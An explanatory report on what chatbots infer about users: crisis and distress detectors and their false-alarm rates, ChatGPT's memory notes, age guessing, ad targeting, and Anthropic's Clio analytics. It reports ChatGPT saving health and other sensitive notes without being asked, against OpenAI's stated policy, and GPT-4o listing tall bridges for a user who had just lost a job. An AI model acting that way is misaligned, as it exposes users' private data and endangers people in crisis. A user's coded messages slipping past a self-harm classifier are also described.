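These scores would be lower for ordinary chatbot users. The people in the study had announced a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and Lee and colleagues caution that they are more willing than most to signal their politics. Many Americans also support neither party. If a third of a chatbot's American users support neither, and a system that must name a party labels about 80% of the rest correctly, only about 53% of all its labels will be correct.

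Results from the donated ChatGPT histories were less impressive. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Garimella had the model guess whether each of the 212 Indians had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 election. It scored 0.59 from the chats, even with up to twenty attempts per person. If 71% of the group had voted for the ruling party, always guessing the ruling party would have scored the same.

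## Detecting distress across a large user base

Distress is one of the few traits that chatbot companies openly look for in conversations. A guess that a user is in danger can lead to a helpline message, an alert to a parent or, in rare cases, a call to the police. Missing a user in danger or flagging one who is safe therefore does more harm than guessing someone's age wrong.

### Four things a detector might look for

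When a user writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight, they have disclosed a crisis, and a system only has to recognise the statement. "I can't face tomorrow", written before an exam, may just express a bad mood that will pass within days. A diagnosis such as depression depends on symptoms that persist for weeks, and many people who have one never mention it to a chatbot.

Distress is hardest to detect when the only evidence is a pattern across questions on different topics. Suppose someone asks in one conversation how to claim unemployment benefit, in another why they can no longer sleep, and in a third how many of their sleeping tablets are safe to take. They never mention distress. The questions could come from someone in danger, or from someone who has lost a job, sleeps badly because of it and is careful with medicines.

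Deployed detectors mostly look for stated crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three categories: suicide and self-harm, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Anthropic uses a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts. Under Anthropic's published protocol, its systems also respond when a user wants to help someone else in distress or is working on fiction about suicide. A novelist may therefore see the same helpline banner as someone in crisis, because a flag is not always a guess about the user.

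OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separately from its ordinary memory, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but OpenAI does not report the final rate of safe responses. The notes can also only record warning signs that appeared earlier, and questions about benefits, sleep and tablets may not contain any.

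A model can miss distress even when the signs are spread across just two topics. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a published test in which GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job. Anthropic's own tests suggest a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The longer tests also penalised the model for being overbearing, so not all of that gap comes from missed signs.

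The people closest to a user can misread a pattern too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who was sleeping badly and feeling anxious while looking for work. Her parents reasonably attributed these common symptoms to the job search. Before her death, she had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her parents, her therapist or her best friend.

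### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of each kind of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users includes only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes those with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts more generally.

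To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and measured how common the conversations were in real use. It did not publish the sample size or the error rates of its detection system. The company calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve. Some users appear in more than one category, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

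If OpenAI had simply counted the users its system flagged, and the system wrongly flagged 1% of users, the estimate would have been about 1% or more, not 0.15%. Either the system wrongly flags far fewer users than that or OpenAI corrected for false flags, and OpenAI doesn't say which in its post. Missed cases lower the estimate. The 0.15% covers only people who show signs of being suicidal, so it excludes someone at risk who asks only for help with a spreadsheet.

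In its May 2026 posts on the subject, OpenAI calls these situations rare or uncommon but gives no new rates. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. This 1% is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's earlier figure is a share of weekly users, and people open Ash to talk about their mental health, so comparing the two can't show whether distress has become more common.

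### Why most flags could be wrong

When 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would show such signs. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 people wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

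Those detection rates are assumptions. Stamatis and colleagues measured actual rates for a language model they used to check Ash's conversations. They ran this "judge" four times on each conversation and counted the conversation as flagged if at least three runs agreed. The judge flagged all six conversations in which clinicians had found suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five of the other 594.

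| Detector | Prevalence | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 0.15% | 90% | 1% | 12% |
| Ash judge, as measured | 1% | 100% | 0.84% | 55% |
| Ash judge's rates at OpenAI's prevalence | 0.15% | 100% | 0.84% | 15% |
| Assumed detector with a tenth of the false flags | 0.15% | 90% | 0.1% | 57% |

The judge looks much better than the assumed detector mainly because distress is more common in Ash's conversations. At OpenAI's prevalence, the judge's flags would be right about 15% of the time. The sample is small, and the study's margin of error for false flags alone means that share could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

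Even this comparison understates how often the judge would wrongly flag users, because it counts only one conversation per user per week. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 16%, so a heavy user who is well could expect to be flagged every month or two.

Predicting what people will do is harder than recognising what they have written. In the United States, roughly 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Even if the assumed detector could predict those deaths with the same error rates, only about 1.2% of its flags would be right. Clinical researchers have studied risk factors such as insomnia, unemployment and past attempts for decades, but each is far more common than suicide, and most people who have one never die by suicide. Patients also hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. To allow for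 this, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had clinicians rate how chatbots handled simulated users who varied in their level of risk and in how openly they spoke about it.

### What a live classifier missed

Ash has two safeguards. A classifier monitors what users type and triggers a banner with crisis resources, and the conversational model can recommend a helpline in its reply. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, tested both on 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research.

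The judge flagged 800 of the conversations, of which the classifier had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 as genuine cases. If the 1% rate from the random sample holds, the 20,000 conversations contained about 200 genuine cases, so the classifier missed roughly 40% of them. That estimate is based on only six cases, but it suggests that the classifier would have been a poor safeguard on its own.

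The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases, which made up for most of the classifier's misses. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm and later wrote only in that code. The classifier didn't flag these messages, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

In the three remaining cases, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent, users received no crisis resources. One user had used the ambiguous abbreviation "SH". Another said afterwards that the conversation had made the urge to cut go away, so a response without a helpline number is not always a bad one.

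The audit also shows how quickly false alarms use up reviewers' time. In September 2025 the researchers sent clinicians any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in its four runs, unless the classifier had already caught it. Of those 276 conversations, 231 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not sustain this workload, so for the December batch the researchers required three flags out of four.

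### Depression in ordinary chat histories

Depression is much more common than suicidal planning, which makes the base-rate problem easier, but its signs are weaker. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who shared their histories and completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. About a quarter (195) scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

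On average, conversations about mental health made up 5.7% of this group's use, compared with 3.1% for the others, and 14.2% of the group's conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%. The group also used words such as "I" and "always" more often. But many people are awake at night for other reasons, including shift workers, new parents and perhaps the Leeds user.

The differences were too small to identify individuals. The best model that used language alone had an AUC of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. Of the people it flagged, 34% had high scores, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. It found just under half of the people with high scores, and these figures mean it also flagged about a third of everyone else. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is not good enough for screening. But it relied on counts of words and word categories,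 so a large language model reading the full conversations might do better.

Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) got much better results with conversations from Ash in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an open language model, to predict users' PHQ-9 scores from their first week of conversations. The PHQ-9 is a version of the questionnaire that adds a question about suicidal thoughts. On 422 users left out of training, the model had an AUC of 0.88. It identified 92% of those who scored 10 or more, and 91% of the users it flagged had scored that high.

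That last figure mostly reflects who uses Ash. About 80% of the test users scored at or above the cut-off of 10, so flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The model also wrongly flagged 36% of the people below the cut-off. With the same error rates and the 25% prevalence in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, only about 46% of its flags would be correct. Even that estimate assumes the model would work as well on requests for coding help as on long accounts of someone's mood.

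The model also seems to have learned the base rate of depression in its training data. It placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the correct band, and usually overestimated how depressed they were. Some of these apparent errors may be due to inaccurate questionnaire scores. Another language model compared the transcripts with the scores and found a direct contradiction in 10% of all cases and a third of those in the minimal band.

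Signs of depression may also differ between groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study of Facebook posts in which the predictions of a model trained on White participants correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. A detector that works well on average could therefore miss more people in one group than in another.

In the role-played conversations that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, GPT-5.4 was limited to a single guess at each person's level on a three-level distress scale, and it was right 65% of the time when it guessed at all. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of people from each level. A more alarming result, that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred at least one sensitive mental-health attribute in 239 of the 240 conversations, was almost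 guaranteed because the model had three guesses, which always cover the three levels of distress.

The conversations were also unusually revealing. The model playing the user received its distress score, with instructions to let the score shape its mood. The severity of the user's depression came up in 86% of these conversations, compared with 27% of the real counselling transcripts that Wang and colleagues used. The real clients' emotions also rose and fell far more within a session, so a single label for their state of mind would be less meaningful.

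### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is a banner with a helpline number. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers the banner. Users can dismiss it without affecting their account, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic would rather offer help that nobody needs than miss someone who could use it, which is sensible when users can dismiss a false alarm with one click.

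Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude reliably offered crisis resources when testers explicitly signalled a crisis, and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject. Moen, whose company sells a mental-health app, reports worse results for other products: a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, and none of 29 mental-health chatbots in another test met a full standard for responding to a crisis.

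Flagging a conversation can also change which model answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which the company said applied safety rules more consistently. A user flagged by mistake then waits longer and perhaps gets a more cautious answer.

Inferring that a user is in distress has greater consequences when someone else is told. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name another adult for the company to notify. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may contact this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the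 risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm has come up, without any of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, but gives no figure for how often that happens.

The contact has to accept an invitation before ChatGPT's crisis feature works, so it does little for someone who first looks for it during a crisis. They also may not find it, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

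For teenagers with linked accounts, parents receive alerts unless they have opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* accepts that some alerts will be false, on the grounds that warning a parent is better than staying silent. So far there is more evidence of the system staying silent than of false alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the results of an assessment by Common Sense Media, whose findings OpenAI disputed. The count alone doesn't give the system's recall, because some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert.

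Human reviewers can remove some false alarms, but only if they have time to read the conversations. The assumed detector would send them about 11,300 of every million users each week. At two minutes per user, reviewing them would take nearly 380 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. A company can shorten the queue by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will miss more people who express distress indirectly.

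### When companies call the police

*Our commitment to community safety* says that OpenAI steers users in distress towards support and may close the accounts of those who appear to be planning violence. The police may become involved in either case. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it was still working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers at risk of harming themselves. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent.

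The best-documented failure to call the police concerned violence. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios involving guns. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

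The detector had worked in this case, but OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required for a referral to the police. Global News reports that the company had made this threshold "more flexible" several months before the letter. A looser threshold should catch more people like the attacker, but it will also send the police to more people who were writing a thriller or venting.

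Misses are easier to document than false alarms. A death leads to an investigation and sometimes a lawsuit, and OpenAI reports that a court has grouped a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Someone who gets an unnecessary banner usually closes it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes some failures to block harmful content to a classifier that underestimated its severity, and acknowledges that safeguards need to be more reliable in long conversations. No comparable public account exists of mistaken calls to parents, so the number of families alarmed unnecessarily is unknown.

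### Laws that require a response

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts. Moen also counted two state laws that required a crisis protocol as of October 2026.

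These duties concern what users express. A chatbot's failure to connect a lost job, insomnia and a question about pills probably doesn't break either law, because the user has not expressed a suicidal thought. Neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum rate of false alarms.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because a company could double it by lowering its detector's threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell how many of the extra referrals reached someone in danger.

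## What deployed assistants store about users and use for advertising

A crisis flag usually leads to a banner the user can close, while a note in a chatbot's memory can affect every later conversation. Since February 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to use memory to choose adverts.

### How a message becomes a memory

When a message contains something that could be useful later, ChatGPT saves a memory while it answers by sending a short note to an internal tool called "bio". It can then use the note in other conversations. Some users ask for this, for instance by typing "remember that I'm a vegetarian". According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may also save useful details without being asked.

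ChatGPT can now draw on earlier conversations directly, as well as on these notes, through a setting that OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls "reference chat history". So it may still use a fact after the user has deleted the note about it.

In 2026 OpenAI also found two new uses for past conversations, in safety summaries and in choosing adverts.

### What 65 people's notes contained

The best evidence on what ChatGPT saves about users is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which Zannettou and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 80 regular users, nearly all in the United States and Europe, who donated copies of their ChatGPT data. The researchers searched the data for confirmations that ChatGPT had saved a note and traced each one to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes in the accounts of 65 people, an average of about 32 each.

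The finding that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a request comes from a keyword search. The researchers looked for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found requests for only 84 notes. The search can miss requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm a vegetarian". It may also miss requests in languages other than English, and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search found only one request in five, ChatGPT would still have created about 80% of the notes unprompted.

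GPT-4o then labelled what the notes contained, using definitions from EU data protection law and a set of categories from psychology.

| Type of information | Share of notes | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Few notes contained special-category data, but more than half of the participants had at least one that did, because each person had so many notes. Health information was the most common kind, stored for 35% of participants.

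Psychological information made up 52% of the notes, but most of these notes were less intimate than the category's name suggests. Nearly three quarters of them recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. One note in the knowledge category recorded that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Only 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes, recorded emotions. One of those described a user who felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

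ChatGPT stored far more about lasting goals than about passing moods, in line with OpenAI's policy. This makes the notes more useful, but a wrong one can do damage for longer. A note that someone wants to leave their job could affect career advice for months after they have decided to stay.

### The policy on sensitive notes

OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as race, religion or health, unless the user explicitly asks. The donated notes suggest that it often saved such information without being asked. About 144 of them contained special-category data. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned such data, users would not have asked for about 60 of the sensitive notes.

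That count depends on GPT-4o's labels, which are not very reliable. Zannettou and colleagues checked them against human labels for 100 notes in English. The two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time on the legal categories, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time. (Its labels for psychological information did much better, with 93% agreement.)

The 74% is an average across personal data and special-category data, so it does not show how accurate the 7% is. Special-category data is rare, so if GPT-4o wrongly applied that label to even 4% of ordinary notes, about 80 of its 144 labels would be mistakes. It may also have missed sensitive notes, which would make the true figure higher.

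Some of the notes are clearly sensitive, whatever the exact count. One recorded that a woman was obese by body mass index and had a high A1C, a measure of blood sugar, along with excessive hunger, frequent urination and burning feet. She had disclosed these details herself, but together they suggest diabetes. Stored details can therefore be enough for a later system to infer something the user never disclosed.

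### How much of memory is inference

According to the study's abstract, 84% of the notes were "directly grounded" in what users had said. The 84% is actually the average share of a note's words that appeared in the user's history, which is a looser measure than the abstract suggests. The note "the user has diabetes" would score well even if the user had written "my mother has diabetes". The history also included ChatGPT's earlier notes, so a mistaken note could raise the score of a later one that repeated it. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that had prompted it, the average fell to 47%.

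A second test better indicates how much ChatGPT inferred. GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported the note.

| Rating | Share of notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user asks for help preparing for a job interview, and the note records that they are preparing for one |
| Logically inferred | 14% | A user asks for cheap meals that give more energy, and the note records that he wants more energy from a better diet |
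| Weakly supported | 5% | A user asks for bands like Nirvana, and the note records that they like Nirvana |
| Unsupported | 4% | A user asks for a cover letter, and the note records their name |

Most of what ChatGPT saved was information users had disclosed, and roughly a fifth was inferences of varying quality. The ratings agreed with human judgments about 94% of the time in a check of 50 notes.

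A low rating doesn't always mean the note was wrong. The name in the last example probably came from a file the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o could not see. The rating for the Nirvana note also seems harsh, since most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably like Nirvana. But someone buying a present for a nephew might ask the same thing.

A highly rated note may still be false, because the researchers compared the notes with what people had typed, which may have been about someone else or may no longer be true.

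Memory also holds only a small part of what the conversations contain. About 20,900 messages in the same conversations did not lead to a note, and GPT-4o flagged personal data for removal in 61% of them. Clearing ChatGPT's memory leaves those messages in place unless the user also deletes the chats.

Zannettou and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would warn users about sensitive notes and suggest safer wording before they send a message. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their tests, more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user.

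The rewording removes a disclosure but protects much less against inference. People who use cannabis are surely more likely than others to ask how to quit it, so the question is still evidence about the person asking. The rewording may stop ChatGPT from saving the fact as a note, which is useful, but a system that builds a profile from topics would lose little information.

### Guessing a user's age

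ChatGPT uses a classifier to infer ordinary users' ages from their behaviour, then acts on the result. A user's stated age is only one of the classifier's signals, so the inferred age can override the one they gave.

All the behavioural signals have other explanations. A teacher may ask about the same homework as a pupil, a nurse on night shifts may be active at the same hours as a teenager, and a new account may belong to a pensioner. Combining the signals should help, but OpenAI's descriptions of the system include no error rates.

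Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to people under 18, and that the classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 45 adults, a third of all flagged accounts. These rates are invented, but they show that many adults could have to prove their age even if the classifier is right about 95% of them. They would have to provide a selfie or an identity document, which is more sensitive than most of the data behind the guess.

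When the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the error is harder to detect because the teenager has little reason to report it, unlike an adult who loses access to something. The teenager could also see adverts, since the advertising system relies on the same guess.

### Three ways to choose an advert

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Labelled adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says that they don't influence the answers.

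Reports about these adverts often run together three methods that raise different privacy problems.

| Method | What the system uses | Does it require a guess about the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the current topic | The conversation on the screen, with general location and language | Only about what they want now |
| Profiling from past chats | Earlier chats, memory, and how the user has reacted to adverts | Yes |
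| Matching a contact list | Email addresses, phone numbers or advertising IDs that an advertiser uploads | No, although the list may itself reflect one |

The simplest way to choose adverts is to match them to the current topic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an advert because of that question. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which are plain-language descriptions of the conversations where they want their adverts to appear. The system treats the hints as guidance and ranks eligible adverts by relevance, each advertiser's bid and other factors.

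Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number, and Email*, tested the system for the news site 404 Media by buying two adverts. Both warned that ChatGPT is not private and that OpenAI hires people to read chats. Cox used the context hint to target users discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT, or current technology and AI. Anyone can do the same, not just large companies.

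Advertisers never receive the chats, but if one asks to advertise in conversations about divorce and someone clicks through to its website, it can guess what that visitor was discussing. The guess would often be wrong, because adverts are only loosely matched to conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes an analysis by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools. About 14% of the adverts SE Ranking collected were no closer to the question beside them than to a randomly chosen question.

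OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) prohibits advertisers who use its contact-list tools from using the resulting data to identify users or infer sensitive information about anyone. This is a contractual promise, and OpenAI may find it hard to tell what advertisers do with their own website records.

Profiling from past chats means that a conversation can affect adverts long after it has ended. If a user has personalised adverts on, the system can choose them using past chats, memory and the adverts the user has hidden or opened. It can also use ChatGPT's personalised answers in the current chat. For example, if an old note about Ramadan leads ChatGPT to mention the pre-dawn meal, that answer could influence which advert appears below it.

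The settings page lists the topics the system uses to personalise adverts, so users can see at least part of their advertising profile. They can delete it, or turn personalisation off and get adverts based only on the current chat. Temporary Chats carry no adverts. People on the free plan can also remove adverts by accepting fewer messages and features.

OpenAI's pages are less clear about whether users have to agree to personalisation first. The FAQ explains how to turn personalisation off and gives February 2026 as the start date for using past chats. Pogorelec reports, based on an August notice, that users will get a choice before personalised adverts begin. Whether users are asked first may depend on the country. Personalised adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where data protection law restricts this kind of profiling.

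### Uploaded lists and tracking on other websites

Advertisers can use contact lists to target ChatGPT users without relying on anything those users have typed. An advertiser uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, OpenAI checks which ones belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target those people or exclude them from a campaign. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the advertiser can also multiply its maximum bid by 0.1 to 10 for people on the list. A later version of the page adds Google advertising IDs, which identify Android phones, to the identifiers advertisers can upload.

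PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users* reports that advertisers had been sharing screenshots of this feature since May, before OpenAI documented it. Cox's article in October brought it to wider attention. The feature is standard in online advertising, as Cox acknowledges, but many users may not realise ChatGPT has it. Cox did not test it with anyone's personal data, as explained in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026).

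An advertiser can target the people on an uploaded list only if the list matches at least 25,000 users, and the advertiser cannot see which individuals matched. An OpenAI spokesperson told Cox that the company usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. These safeguards make it hard to single out one person, but they do not stop an advertiser from reaching a large group that shares a sensitive trait.

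OpenAI's terms of November 2026 ban data related to sexual orientation, religion, health, political opinions and similar traits. They also require advertisers to have collected the data themselves rather than bought it from a data broker. But a list of email addresses looks the same whether it comes from a shoe shop or a gay bookshop, so OpenAI would need to know where the list came from to enforce the ban.

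OpenAI also receives information about what ChatGPT users do on other websites. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) examined the code that advertisers install on their own sites to measure results. ChatGPT creates an identifier tied to the user's account and stores it in a cookie. When the user later visits a site with OpenAI's code, the browser sends the identifier back to OpenAI along with details of the page. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and observed the code on 1,029 web addresses over several months.

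The experiment shows that OpenAI can connect some browsing to a ChatGPT account, but not that it uses the browsing to choose adverts. Its advertising FAQ describes the signals it uses to choose them as information that stays within ChatGPT. If OpenAI combined this browsing with users' chats, it would have a mix similar to the searches and chats in the donated Indian data, where searches revealed some traits better than chats did.

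### Where adverts may not appear

When the tests began, OpenAI promised not to show adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The rules became less strict within two months.

| Month in 2026 | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stops blocking adverts by default beside medical, legal and financial advice |
| July | OpenAI clarifies which kinds of health and finance advertising it allows, and in which countries |
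| August | Licensed legal services may advertise in the United States |
| November | OpenAI gives more detail on which conversations count as sensitive |

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* still bars adverts from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them when someone is grieving, lonely, in serious financial trouble or emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The policy excludes political campaigning and contentious identity issues as well. A general question about hay fever tablets could now carry an advert, but a conversation about the user's own cancer should not.

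SE Ranking found adverts beside 28.7% of the healthcare questions it tried in July. Search Engine Journal notes that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules, because the questions were commercial and didn't describe anyone's illness. It also found that by August OpenAI still hadn't changed the broader promise in its February announcement, so a user who read only the announcement would expect more protection than the rules give.

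A system must recognise that someone is lonely before it can keep adverts away from them, so this protection depends on inference and is likely to fail in the same cases as the crisis detectors. A user who writes about their grief should be easy to recognise. But the system may show a mattress advert to the Leeds user who keeps waking at half past four, because it can detect their strain only by connecting that question with the family quarrel.

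OpenAI's list of sensitive conversations does not include religion, except where it becomes a contentious identity issue. A question about fasting at work could therefore qualify for adverts, although the adverts may not refer to religion in any meaningful way. The policy's examples are not exhaustive, so OpenAI may exclude other conversations from advertising too.

A larger gap is that the placement rules cover where an advert appears, but not whether an earlier conversation about depression can help select an advert beside today's question about holidays. ChatGPT's memory contains health information about many users, and the advertising system may draw on that memory when personalised adverts are on. OpenAI could be filtering out health information before it reaches the advertising system, but its placement rules do not require this.

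In October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and adverts on its apps from mid-December. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics and health to select adverts. OpenAI's placement rules instead limit which conversations can carry adverts.

Neither approach deals with indirect clues. In the study of Facebook users, likes predicted men's sexual orientation fairly well even though few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay. An advertising system that ignored every conversation about sexuality could still learn that people who ask about certain musicals and cosmetics tend to respond to certain adverts. It would not need a label for the group, and its engineers might never notice that the pattern correlated with sexual orientation.

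### Who sees the adverts

An outside audit tested whether ChatGPT shows adverts to some groups more than others. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They ran more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three per 100 conversations.

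Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to get adverts. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for each extra $1,000 of median household income. If the pattern holds across the whole income range, an account with an income $50,000 higher than another's would have about 36% of its odds (0.98 to the power of 50). The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they caution that the sample was too small to rule one out.

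The audit does not establish what caused the income gap. ChatGPT might have inferred the accounts' incomes from their conversations, but the simulated users may also have asked about different things, or advertisers may have targeted particular areas. The system uses general location to choose adverts, and the researchers had built the accounts around neighbourhoods, so it could have treated richer and poorer users differently without inferring their incomes. A follow-up could separate these explanations by varying the accounts' conversations and locations independently.

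## Usage analytics and the limits of anonymised logs

Companies also analyse conversations in bulk to find out which tasks to improve, what kinds of misuse are spreading and where their safety filters make mistakes. Some patterns are visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of accounts that all asked Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

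Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) presents early results from three outside research groups, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers did not see the conversations. They wrote questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received the totals. A Stanford group found that more than half of its conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. An Oxford group found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, a finding that depends on the model's guesses about how users felt.

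### How Clio works

All three groups used Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It turns conversations into descriptions of groups of conversations.

| Step | What happens | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facets | A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants | An instruction to leave out private information |
| Clustering | Software groups conversations that have similar answers | Nothing at this step alone |
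| Minimum sizes | Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations | A fixed rule |
| Summaries | A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and description | An instruction to leave out private information |
| Privacy audit | A model scores each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2 | The model's judgement |

A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its topic, its language or the number of messages. To cluster the answers, Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

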